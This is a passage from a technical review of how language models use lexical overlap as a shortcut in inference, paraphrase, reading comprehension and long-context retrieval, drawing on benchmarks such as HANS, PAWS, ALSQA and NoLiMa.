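Both tendencies also appear in GPT-5.1, a much newer model. Sun, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles*, tested it on sets of 3,000 MNLI pairs, with the three labels equally common in each set. When overlap was above 80%, it answered "entailment" 43.1% of the time and "neutral" 21.4%. When overlap was below 20%, it answered "neutral" 37.2% of the time. These shifts are small compared with BERT's errors. Overlap may not fully explain the increase in "entailment"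 answers, because GPT-5.1 also gave that answer about 39% of the time on pairs selected for a short hypothesis or for words such as "might".

### When every option has the same overlap

In NLI, overlap pushes a model towards one label. In multiple-choice reading, it can only favour one option over another. Suppose a model calculates the score of option i as

sᵢ = w × (overlap of option i) + (everything else)

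where w is the weight it gives to overlap. If every option gains the same amount of overlap, every score rises by the same amount. The probabilities don't change, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. That is why the cue disappears when a writer repeats the question's words equally in every option.

An NLI model that judged those options one at a time would have no such protection. If its scores for entailment and non-entailment were equal, adding one point to the entailment score would raise the probability of entailment from 0.50 to 0.73, and this could happen for every option. A real network may combine overlap with other features in ways that don't cancel exactly, but the difference between the tasks remains.

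Other shortcuts can remain even when lexical overlap doesn't distinguish the answer choices. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) studied a task in which a model reads a claim and a reason and picks the assumption that connects them. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. The two assumptions share most of their words, so overlap with the claim and reason can hardly separate them. The models score each assumption separately and then apply a softmax, as in multiple-choice reading.

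BERT's best run reached 77%, close to the 80% average for untrained people. When BERT was given only the two assumptions, without the claim or the reason, its best run still reached 71%, so it must have used clues in the assumptions themselves.

The strongest single clue was the word "not". In 64% of the questions, only one of the two assumptions contains it, and that assumption is correct 61% of the time. Someone who followed this clue and guessed on the other questions would score

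0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.50 ≈ 0.57

or 57%. In the test questions alone, the assumption with "not" is correct only 52% of the time, so BERT must have used other clues as well.

Niven and Kao then added a copy of each question with the claim negated, which makes the other assumption correct. A model that ignores the claim picks the same assumption both times and gets exactly one of the two right. BERT's best score fell to 53%. A similar control for reading comprehension would change the question so that a different option becomes correct, while leaving the options unchanged.

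### What the model overlooks

The hardest pairs in HANS and PAWS contain the same words in a different order, so they show that models neglect word order. Misleading sentences in reading tests, however, often use some different words from the question. Jia and Liang's distractor about television changed "ABC" to "NBC" and "domestic" to "foreign". A model could reject it based on those two words, without using word order.

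The amount of overlap that misleads a model may also differ between the tasks. In the SNLI results, BERT's accuracy on non-entailments rises from 13.3% to 83.0% once a few of the hypothesis's words are missing from the premise. But Jia and Liang's sentence, which was typical of those that misled reading models, kept only four of the question's six content words. One likely reason is that an NLI model can treat a mismatched word as a sign of non-entailment, while a reading model must choose a span and may take the best match. The comparison is rough because the studies count words differently and use different models.

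These errors may therefore need different remedies. DA couldn't learn the overlap cases in HANS even from thousands of examples, because it had no information about word order. Wang and Bansal, by contrast, made a reading model somewhat more resistant to distractor sentences by marking which words had synonyms or antonyms in the other text.

A reading model also has to identify which fact answers the question. Suppose the question about the club is "How many children had signed up by autumn?" and one option is "Twelve". In the passage, twelve children joined in spring, so an NLI model would be right to accept that statement, but the statement doesn't answer the question.

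One can combine the question and option into a single hypothesis, "The number of children signed up by autumn was twelve", which the passage contradicts. This makes reading comprehension a form of NLI, and Shinoda and colleagues modelled their multiple-choice shortcuts on those in NLI because of this similarity. But the conversion works only if the model takes "by autumn" into account, the kind of detail a keyword matcher may ignore.

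| | Inference | Paraphrase | Multiple-choice reading | Span extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts compared | Hypothesis and premise | Two sentences | Each option with the question and passage | Question and passage |
| Overlap favours | "Entailment" | "Paraphrase" | The option with more matches | A span near more matches |
| What the model may overlook | Word order and grammar | Word order | Which fact answers the question | A changed name or detail |

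The table slightly overstates the difference between the tasks. In reading tasks where the passage may not contain an answer, overlap can also push a model towards a single label, "answerable". Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, tested this along with HANS and PAWS and found that reliance on overlap differed greatly between tasks.

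### One habit or several?

The strongest reason to suspect a shared heuristic is that matching words usually gives the right answer in NLI, paraphrase and reading comprehension datasets, and the models trained on them are often the same. If these models can already detect repeated words through attention, as Shinoda and colleagues suggest, they can use that ability for any task.

Rajaee and colleagues tested BERT before any NLI training to find where the overlap bias comes from. They had it fill in "yes", "maybe" or "no" between the premise and the hypothesis. It scored 57.5% on the HANS entailments and 53.1% on the non-entailments, so it showed little bias. After training on only 32 examples, it scored 98.3% on the entailments and 3.3% on the non-entailments. They conclude that the bias comes from training on the task.

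But before this training, BERT was barely better than guessing on HANS, so any existing bias would have been hard to detect. Its rapid change may mean that earlier training had made it easy for BERT to start relying on matching words. In another experiment, the researchers balanced the labels at each level of overlap, which removes most of the benefit of relying on overlap. With K = 32, BERT still scored 82.2% on entailments and 21.5% on non-entailments, though results varied widely between runs. However, every HANS pair has full overlap, so a general preference for predicting entailment would produce the same gap.

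If models use the same heuristic across tasks, training that weakens it in one task should weaken it in another. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) trained BERT on paraphrase identification and natural language inference together, then tested it on the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions.

| Training data | Accuracy on PAWS |
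|---|---|
| Quora only | 36.1% |
| Quora, MNLI, SNLI and HANS | 45.9% |
| The same without HANS | 45.3% |
| The same without MNLI | 42.3% |
| All four, without 228 same-word non-paraphrases from Quora | 38.2% |

NLI training helped with paraphrases, but the HANS pairs contributed almost nothing, even though half of them contradict the overlap rule. Removing just 228 exceptions from the Quora data eliminated most of the gain. Tu and colleagues conclude that training on several tasks mainly helps a model learn from the exceptions in the task it is tested on. On inference, adding paraphrase data and SNLI raised BERT's HANS score from 62.5% to 68.2% but didn't help RoBERTa.

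These results suggest, but do not establish, that models use a separate heuristic for each task. HANS sentences are short and come from a few templates, so a model may learn the templates without learning anything general about word order. Each task also had its own output layer, which could retain a rule specific to that task.

Training a model not to rely on overlap doesn't always transfer to new sentences, even within NLI. McCoy and colleagues tested BERT on comparisons such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog", which HANS doesn't contain. Training with HANS-like pairs raised accuracy on the short non-entailments from 28% to 73%, but on the long ones only from 26% to 33%. When the researchers left the passive entailments out of the added training pairs, BERT got none of them right, probably because the passives that remained were all non-entailments. A failure to transfer to another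 task is therefore weak evidence that models use a different heuristic there.

The evidence fits the idea that models have a common tendency to use matching words as a cue, from which they learn a different rule for each task. Tu and colleagues didn't test reading comprehension, so their experiment can't show whether training a model not to rely on overlap in NLI or paraphrase would make it less likely to choose option A in the club example.

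## Does the reliance on matching words fade as models grow?

The BERT-type models in these comparisons have at most a few hundred million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and some chat models have hundreds of times more. A larger model may be harder to mislead with text that repeats the question's words, yet still depend on shared words to find the right sentence in a long document. It may also use shared words only when it has no better clues. The evidence for each of these possibilities is different.

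### A score for reliance on overlap

Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on overlap with a score they call HEUR, short for heuristic. They test a model on pairs of texts that share nearly all their words and calculate

HEUR = accuracy where overlap suggests the right answer − accuracy where it suggests the wrong one

ALSQA is a reading comprehension test of 365 questions. Annotators took SQuAD 2.0 questions that shared few content words with the passage and reworded them until more than 85% of each question's content words appeared in it. About half of the questions have no answer in the passage. For example, one passage describes the borders of a region in California. "What borders with the state of Nevada?" has an answer, the Mojave Desert. "What is at the south border with Arizona?" has no answer, although the passage contains "south", "border" and "Arizona".

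ELECTRA-base, a model about the size of BERT-base, recognised 90.8% of the answerable questions and 53.7% of the unanswerable ones after one pass through the training data. Its HEUR is therefore 90.8 − 53.7 = 37.1. A model that ignored overlap and recognised both kinds equally often would score 0.

The table gives HEUR after one and six passes through the training data. The inference and paraphrase rows use HANS and PAWS, respectively. In the "answerable or not" row, the model only decides whether the passage contains an answer, while in the span rows it also learned to mark the answer.

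| Task and model | Base size, 1 pass | Base size, 6 passes | Large size, 1 pass | Large size, 6 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, BERT | 93.7 | 18.5 | 63.5 | 14.6 |
| Inference, RoBERTa | 89.7 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 7.2 |
| Paraphrase, RoBERTa | 84.4 | 68.2 | 76.0 | 70.9 |
| Paraphrase, ELECTRA | 71.8 | 54.4 | 74.5 | 51.7 |
| Reading, answerable or not, ELECTRA | 37.1 | 35.9 | 18.1 | 18.8 |
| Reading, span, ELECTRA | 36.6 | 31.2 | 20.4 | 11.7 |
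| Reading, span, RoBERTa | 18.9 | 20.2 | 11.2 | 13.8 |

(The published table gives 4.2 for RoBERTa-large after six passes on inference, but the two accuracies beside it, 99.6% and 92.4%, differ by 7.2.)

The larger model has the lower HEUR in 12 of the 14 comparisons, including all six for reading. Longer training lowers HEUR a great deal in inference and somewhat in paraphrase. In reading, it lowers HEUR for ELECTRA's span models, hardly changes it for the "answerable or not" models, and slightly raises it for RoBERTa.

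A lower HEUR doesn't always mean better reading. After one training pass, BERT-base got 97.3% of the HANS entailments and 3.6% of the non-entailments right. After six, it got 62.0% and 43.5%. HEUR fell by 75 points, but average accuracy rose only from about 50%, the same as guessing, to 53%. BERT-base had mostly stopped labeling everything an entailment, but it hadn't learned to tell the two apart. RoBERTa-large did learn to, and got more than 90% of both right.

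In reading comprehension, performance does improve with size. ELECTRA-large recognised 71.4% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 53.7% for the base model and 31.4% for a small version, while all three recognised about 90% of the answerable ones. Bandel and colleagues stress that such gains barely show on ordinary test questions. This holds for inference, where BERT-large beat BERT-base by about one point on MNLI, but not for SQuAD 2.0, where ELECTRA-large beat the base model by nearly seven points. ELECTRA-large's gain on unanswerable questions may therefore simply reflect better reading comprehension overall.

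To explain the effect of size, Bandel and colleagues measured how well BERT and RoBERTa, before any training on these tasks, predict the words of 3,000 sentences from new Wikipedia articles. The large versions had 15% to 33% lower perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) on the most unusual sentences, but only 4% to 8% lower on the most typical ones. The researchers suggest that larger models learn more from rare examples, such as the few training pairs that contradict the overlap rule. This fits Tu and colleagues' findings on exceptions in training data, though nobody has shown that predicting unusual sentences better causes the lower HEUR.

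Size doesn't make up for training on the task. Sun and colleagues tested three chat models on HANS without giving them any examples. Accuracy was 65.5% for Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), 73.7% for Gemma 3 (27 billion) and 76.2% for Qwen3 (235 billion). RoBERTa-large, with about 0.4 billion parameters, averaged 96% on the overlap part of HANS after six training passes through MNLI. The comparison is rough because the chat models were tested on all of HANS, but a model hundreds of times larger clearly still makes many errors on these sentences.

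### Finding a sentence that shares no words

A model can avoid traps like these and still depend on matching words to find information. Researchers often test how well models find information by hiding one sentence (the needle) in a long, irrelevant text (the haystack) and asking about it. Chat models score almost perfectly on ordinary versions of this test, but the questions in those versions usually repeat some of the needle's words.

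*NoLiMa* (2025), a benchmark by Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, removes the help of matching words. One needle, the sentence a model has to find in a long text, is "Then Stuart mentioned that he has been vegan for years." The question, "Which character cannot eat Brandade?", shares no words with it. To answer, a model has to know that Brandade is made with fish and that vegans don't eat fish.

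In a short text, good models make this connection easily. The table uses results from Adobe Research's *NoLiMa* repository for two families of models. The short-text score comes from texts of up to 1,000 tokens. The last column shows the 32,000-token score as a share of the short-text score.

| Model | Short text | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 76.7% | 31.9% | 14.2% | 19% |
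| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 94.5% | 62.7% | 43.2% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 94.7% | 60.1% | 38.0% | 40% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 73.6% | 7.5% | 0.9% | 1% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 87.4% | 27.4% | 7.3% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 88.6% | 32.7% | 9.5% | 11% |

Larger models do better up to a point, but the largest Llama does slightly worse on long texts than a Llama less than a fifth of its size. GPT-4.1, the best model on the list, fell from 97.0% on short texts to 79.8% at 32,000 tokens and 64.7% at 128,000. These drops can't be due to a lack of knowledge, because the same models answer most of the questions correctly when the texts are short.

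Long texts might make any question harder, so the drop has to be compared with the drop on questions that share words with the answer. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) allows a rough comparison by testing two small models on *NoLiMa* and on QA-1, which hides SQuAD passages among other passages. Between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 36.7% to 17.2% on *NoLiMa*, but only from 86.4% to 77.0% on QA-1. Qwen3-4B fell from 30.6% to 4.0% on *NoLiMa* and from 85.2% to 75.4% on QA-1. SQuAD questions usually repeat words from the passage, as earlier sections showed, but they also require less outside knowledge, so shared words may not explain the whole difference.

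In *NoLiMa*'s controlled tests, accuracy on long texts drops much less when the question repeats the wording of the needle, the planted sentence that contains the answer. Adding a distractor sentence that repeats the question's keyword without answering the question lowers accuracy further.

The researchers attribute the drops to attention, which has a harder job in long texts when no literal match points to the needle. A simplified calculation shows why length would matter. Suppose one relevant token has an attention score d points higher than each of the other tokens in a text of n tokens. A softmax gives it a weight of

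e^d / (e^d + n − 1)

If d is 10 for an exact match and 5 for a looser association (both values are invented), the attention weights are 0.96 and 0.13 in a text of 1,000 tokens, and 0.41 and 0.005 in a text of 32,000 tokens. In the longer text, the exact match still has a large weight, while the association has almost none. Real models combine many sets of attention weights, so this is only a sketch.

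Some evidence supports the explanation. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation* changes only how a model handles word positions, based on the question. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 36.7% to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens and from 17.2% to 29.1% at 32,000. The model must already have had the knowledge to answer some of the questions it had been getting wrong. Even with the change, its score fell by about half between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens.

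### Newer models

In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) adapted *NoLiMa* for newer models, using texts of up to a million characters (roughly 240,000 tokens). In one version, they added a second sentence with the missing fact, such as "Then Yuki mentioned that Brandade is a fish-based dish made with salted cod." This sentence repeats the question's most distinctive word, while the sentence about the vegan still shares none of its distinctive words. Models had to list the numbers of all the lines they based their answer on.

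| Model | Cited the sentence without a match | Cited the sentence with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5 | 95.1% | 98.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 78.5% | 85.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.4% | 80.8% |
| o3-mini | 54.9% | 88.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.1% | 29.4% |
| GPT-4o | 71.3% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.6% | 21.4% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 11.8% | 6.5% |

Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 nearly always found the sentence that had no matching word, far more often than the models of early 2025 did. Both already have stronger successors. The test is narrow, though, because it uses only two facts (a character is vegan or lactose intolerant) in slightly different wordings.

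The o3-mini result looks most like reliance on matching words, but position could also explain it. The researchers always put the sentence about the character in the middle of the text, where models often miss information, and moved the other sentence between the beginning, the end and two places in between. The opposite pattern in GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 isn't evidence against matching, because a model that learned what Brandade is during training may find the matching sentence without needing to cite it.

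In another test by Banerjee and colleagues, the question is "Which smart wearable was launched by a company based in Mumbai?" One line of the text states that Himalaya Inc. launched a smart wearable called FitBand, and another that the company is based in Mumbai. The model has to combine the two lines, but both share words with the question. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 98% at every text length, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 93% and 100% on texts of up to 700,000 characters. So even Sonnet 4.5, which missed the unmatched sentence about a third of the time in the other test, can usually combine two facts. However, the two relevant lines are also easier to find because the irrelevant lines in this test are very different from them.

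Search programs can reintroduce the problem before a model reads anything. Many systems first select the lines most similar to a question and give the model only those. Banerjee and colleagues tested this with questions like the one about Brandade. The program had to return more than 202,000 characters of a million-character text, a fifth of the whole, to include all the evidence. It needed to return far fewer for questions that name the fact more directly, such as those about fish-based meals.

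### Several cues at once

Text that misleads a model in practice may contain cues besides shared words, so Sun and colleagues built 6,000 inference pairs in which five cues all favour "entailment". The cues are high word overlap, similar meaning, a hypothesis shorter than the premise, a word such as "might", and a "he" in the hypothesis where the premise mentions a mostly male occupation. Each pair in a second set contains three of the five cues, chosen at random. Guessing gives an accuracy of 33%.

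| Model | Three cues | Three cues, with reasoning | Five cues | Five cues, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 68.6% | 71.4% | 53.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.5% | 81.7% | 54.7% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 70.7% | 87.9% | 55.8% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.9% | 82.3% | 61.1% | 63.4% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that simple cues together are a serious problem. But they don't test the same pairs with and without high overlap, so the scores can't show how much overlap contributes. The cue about occupations may matter more. In tests of one cue at a time, GPT-5.1 answered "entailment" 58.9% of the time with that cue and 43.1% with high overlap.

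Some of the labels are also debatable. If a premise describes Morgan, a plumber who builds furniture, and the hypothesis is "He might build furniture", the pair is labeled "neutral" because the premise doesn't give Morgan's gender. Many people would assume that "he" is Morgan. A third of the five-cue pairs depend on this assumption, so a careful reader who made it would score at most 67% on them. That doesn't explain all the errors, since the models also did worse on contradictions than on entailments.

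Size helped a little within the Qwen3 family. The average probability that the models gave "entailment" on these pairs fell slightly as they grew from 8 to 14 to 32 billion parameters.

Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, studied a different surface cue, the phrases a model uses in its own reasoning. They didn't test word overlap between question, passage and options. They had nine models answer 21,500 multiple-choice questions, including some from RACE and CosmosQA, and used regression to find phrases associated with a high probability for the chosen option. "Final answer" was one such phrase in Nemotron's reasoning, while "perhaps" was associated with lower confidence in several models. The same phrase could have opposite effects in different models.

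The researchers then told models to avoid the phrases linked to high confidence. For the Qwen3 reasoning model, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.198 to 0.166. But it fell almost as much, to 0.167, when they told the model to use those phrases, so any extra instruction may have the same effect. This matters for studies of word matching because a model's final confidence can depend on how it phrases its reasoning. When a model gives a high probability to an option that repeats the question's words, the repetition may not be the reason.

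### When nothing better is available

The idea that models use overlap only as a last resort has the least direct support. The small ELECTRA model's results fit this idea, because it called most of the unanswerable ALSQA questions answerable. Random guessing would have got about half of them right, so the model seems to have relied on overlap when it couldn't tell whether the passage contained an answer. The harm from distractors in *NoLiMa* also fits, since a repeated keyword is easier to find in a long text than the right sentence.

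The options-only tests showed that recent models can use weak clues when they have little else, though overlap with the question wasn't one of those clues. On the Spanish medical exams, where models had the full question, surface features made no clear difference.

But models don't seem to use overlap only when they lack other evidence. GPT-5.1 had both sentences, which were enough to settle the answer, yet it still leaned slightly towards "entailment" on high-overlap pairs, though overlap may not be the whole reason. Sun and colleagues also found that cues can offset each other. When pairs combined low overlap, which favours "neutral", with similar meaning, which favours "entailment", Gemma 3 scored 74.3%, compared with 71.5% for pairs with only low overlap and 73.6% for pairs with only similar meaning. Models probably weigh overlap together with the other evidence, and overlap decides the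 answer when that evidence is weak.

### Does reasoning first help?

Reasoning before answering helps models find sentences that don't match the question's wording, but it helps less as texts get longer. Adobe Research tested this on *NoLiMa-Hard*, the ten most difficult pairs of questions and needles (the sentences to be found).

| Model | Short text | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
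|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.3% | 55.5% | 16.7% | 8.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, with written steps | 97.1% | 73.0% | 31.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.5% | 47.2% | 13.4% | 9.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 89.5% | 48.5% | 21.9% | 15.7% |
| o4-mini (reasoning model) | 99.6% | 57.4% | 20.2% | 11.7% |
| o3 (reasoning model) | 100.0% | 94.4% | 74.9% | 58.5% |

Llama and Gemini 2.5 Flash give the fairest comparison, because each was tested with and without reasoning. Writing out reasoning steps nearly doubled Llama's score at 16,000 tokens but added only about one point at 32,000. The gap between o3 and o4-mini shows that the ability to reason isn't enough by itself.

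Reasoning may help partly by supplying a word to match. If a model writes that Brandade contains fish and so a vegan couldn't eat it, it can then match "vegan" to the same word in the passage. That would make the task more like an ordinary needle test. It would also explain why reasoning sometimes fails, since the model might mention a fish allergy instead and try to match the wrong word. This is a conjecture, but researchers could check it by comparing the words in a model's reasoning with those in the needle.

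Asking for evidence can have a similar effect. When Banerjee and colleagues required line numbers along with the answer, Claude Sonnet and Gemini models gained 9 to 19 points on *NoLiMa* texts of 300,000 to 900,000 characters. But on questions about news articles, the same requirement lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy by 21 points and Nemotron's by 27.

For traps made of several cues, the benefit of reasoning depended on the model and the test. Reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score by 17 points on the three-cue set but by only one point on the five-cue set. Claude Opus 4.7 gained less than three points on either set. If a third of the five-cue labels depend on how a reader understands "he", more reasoning may not change the answers much, because a model can reason at length and still treat Morgan as a man.
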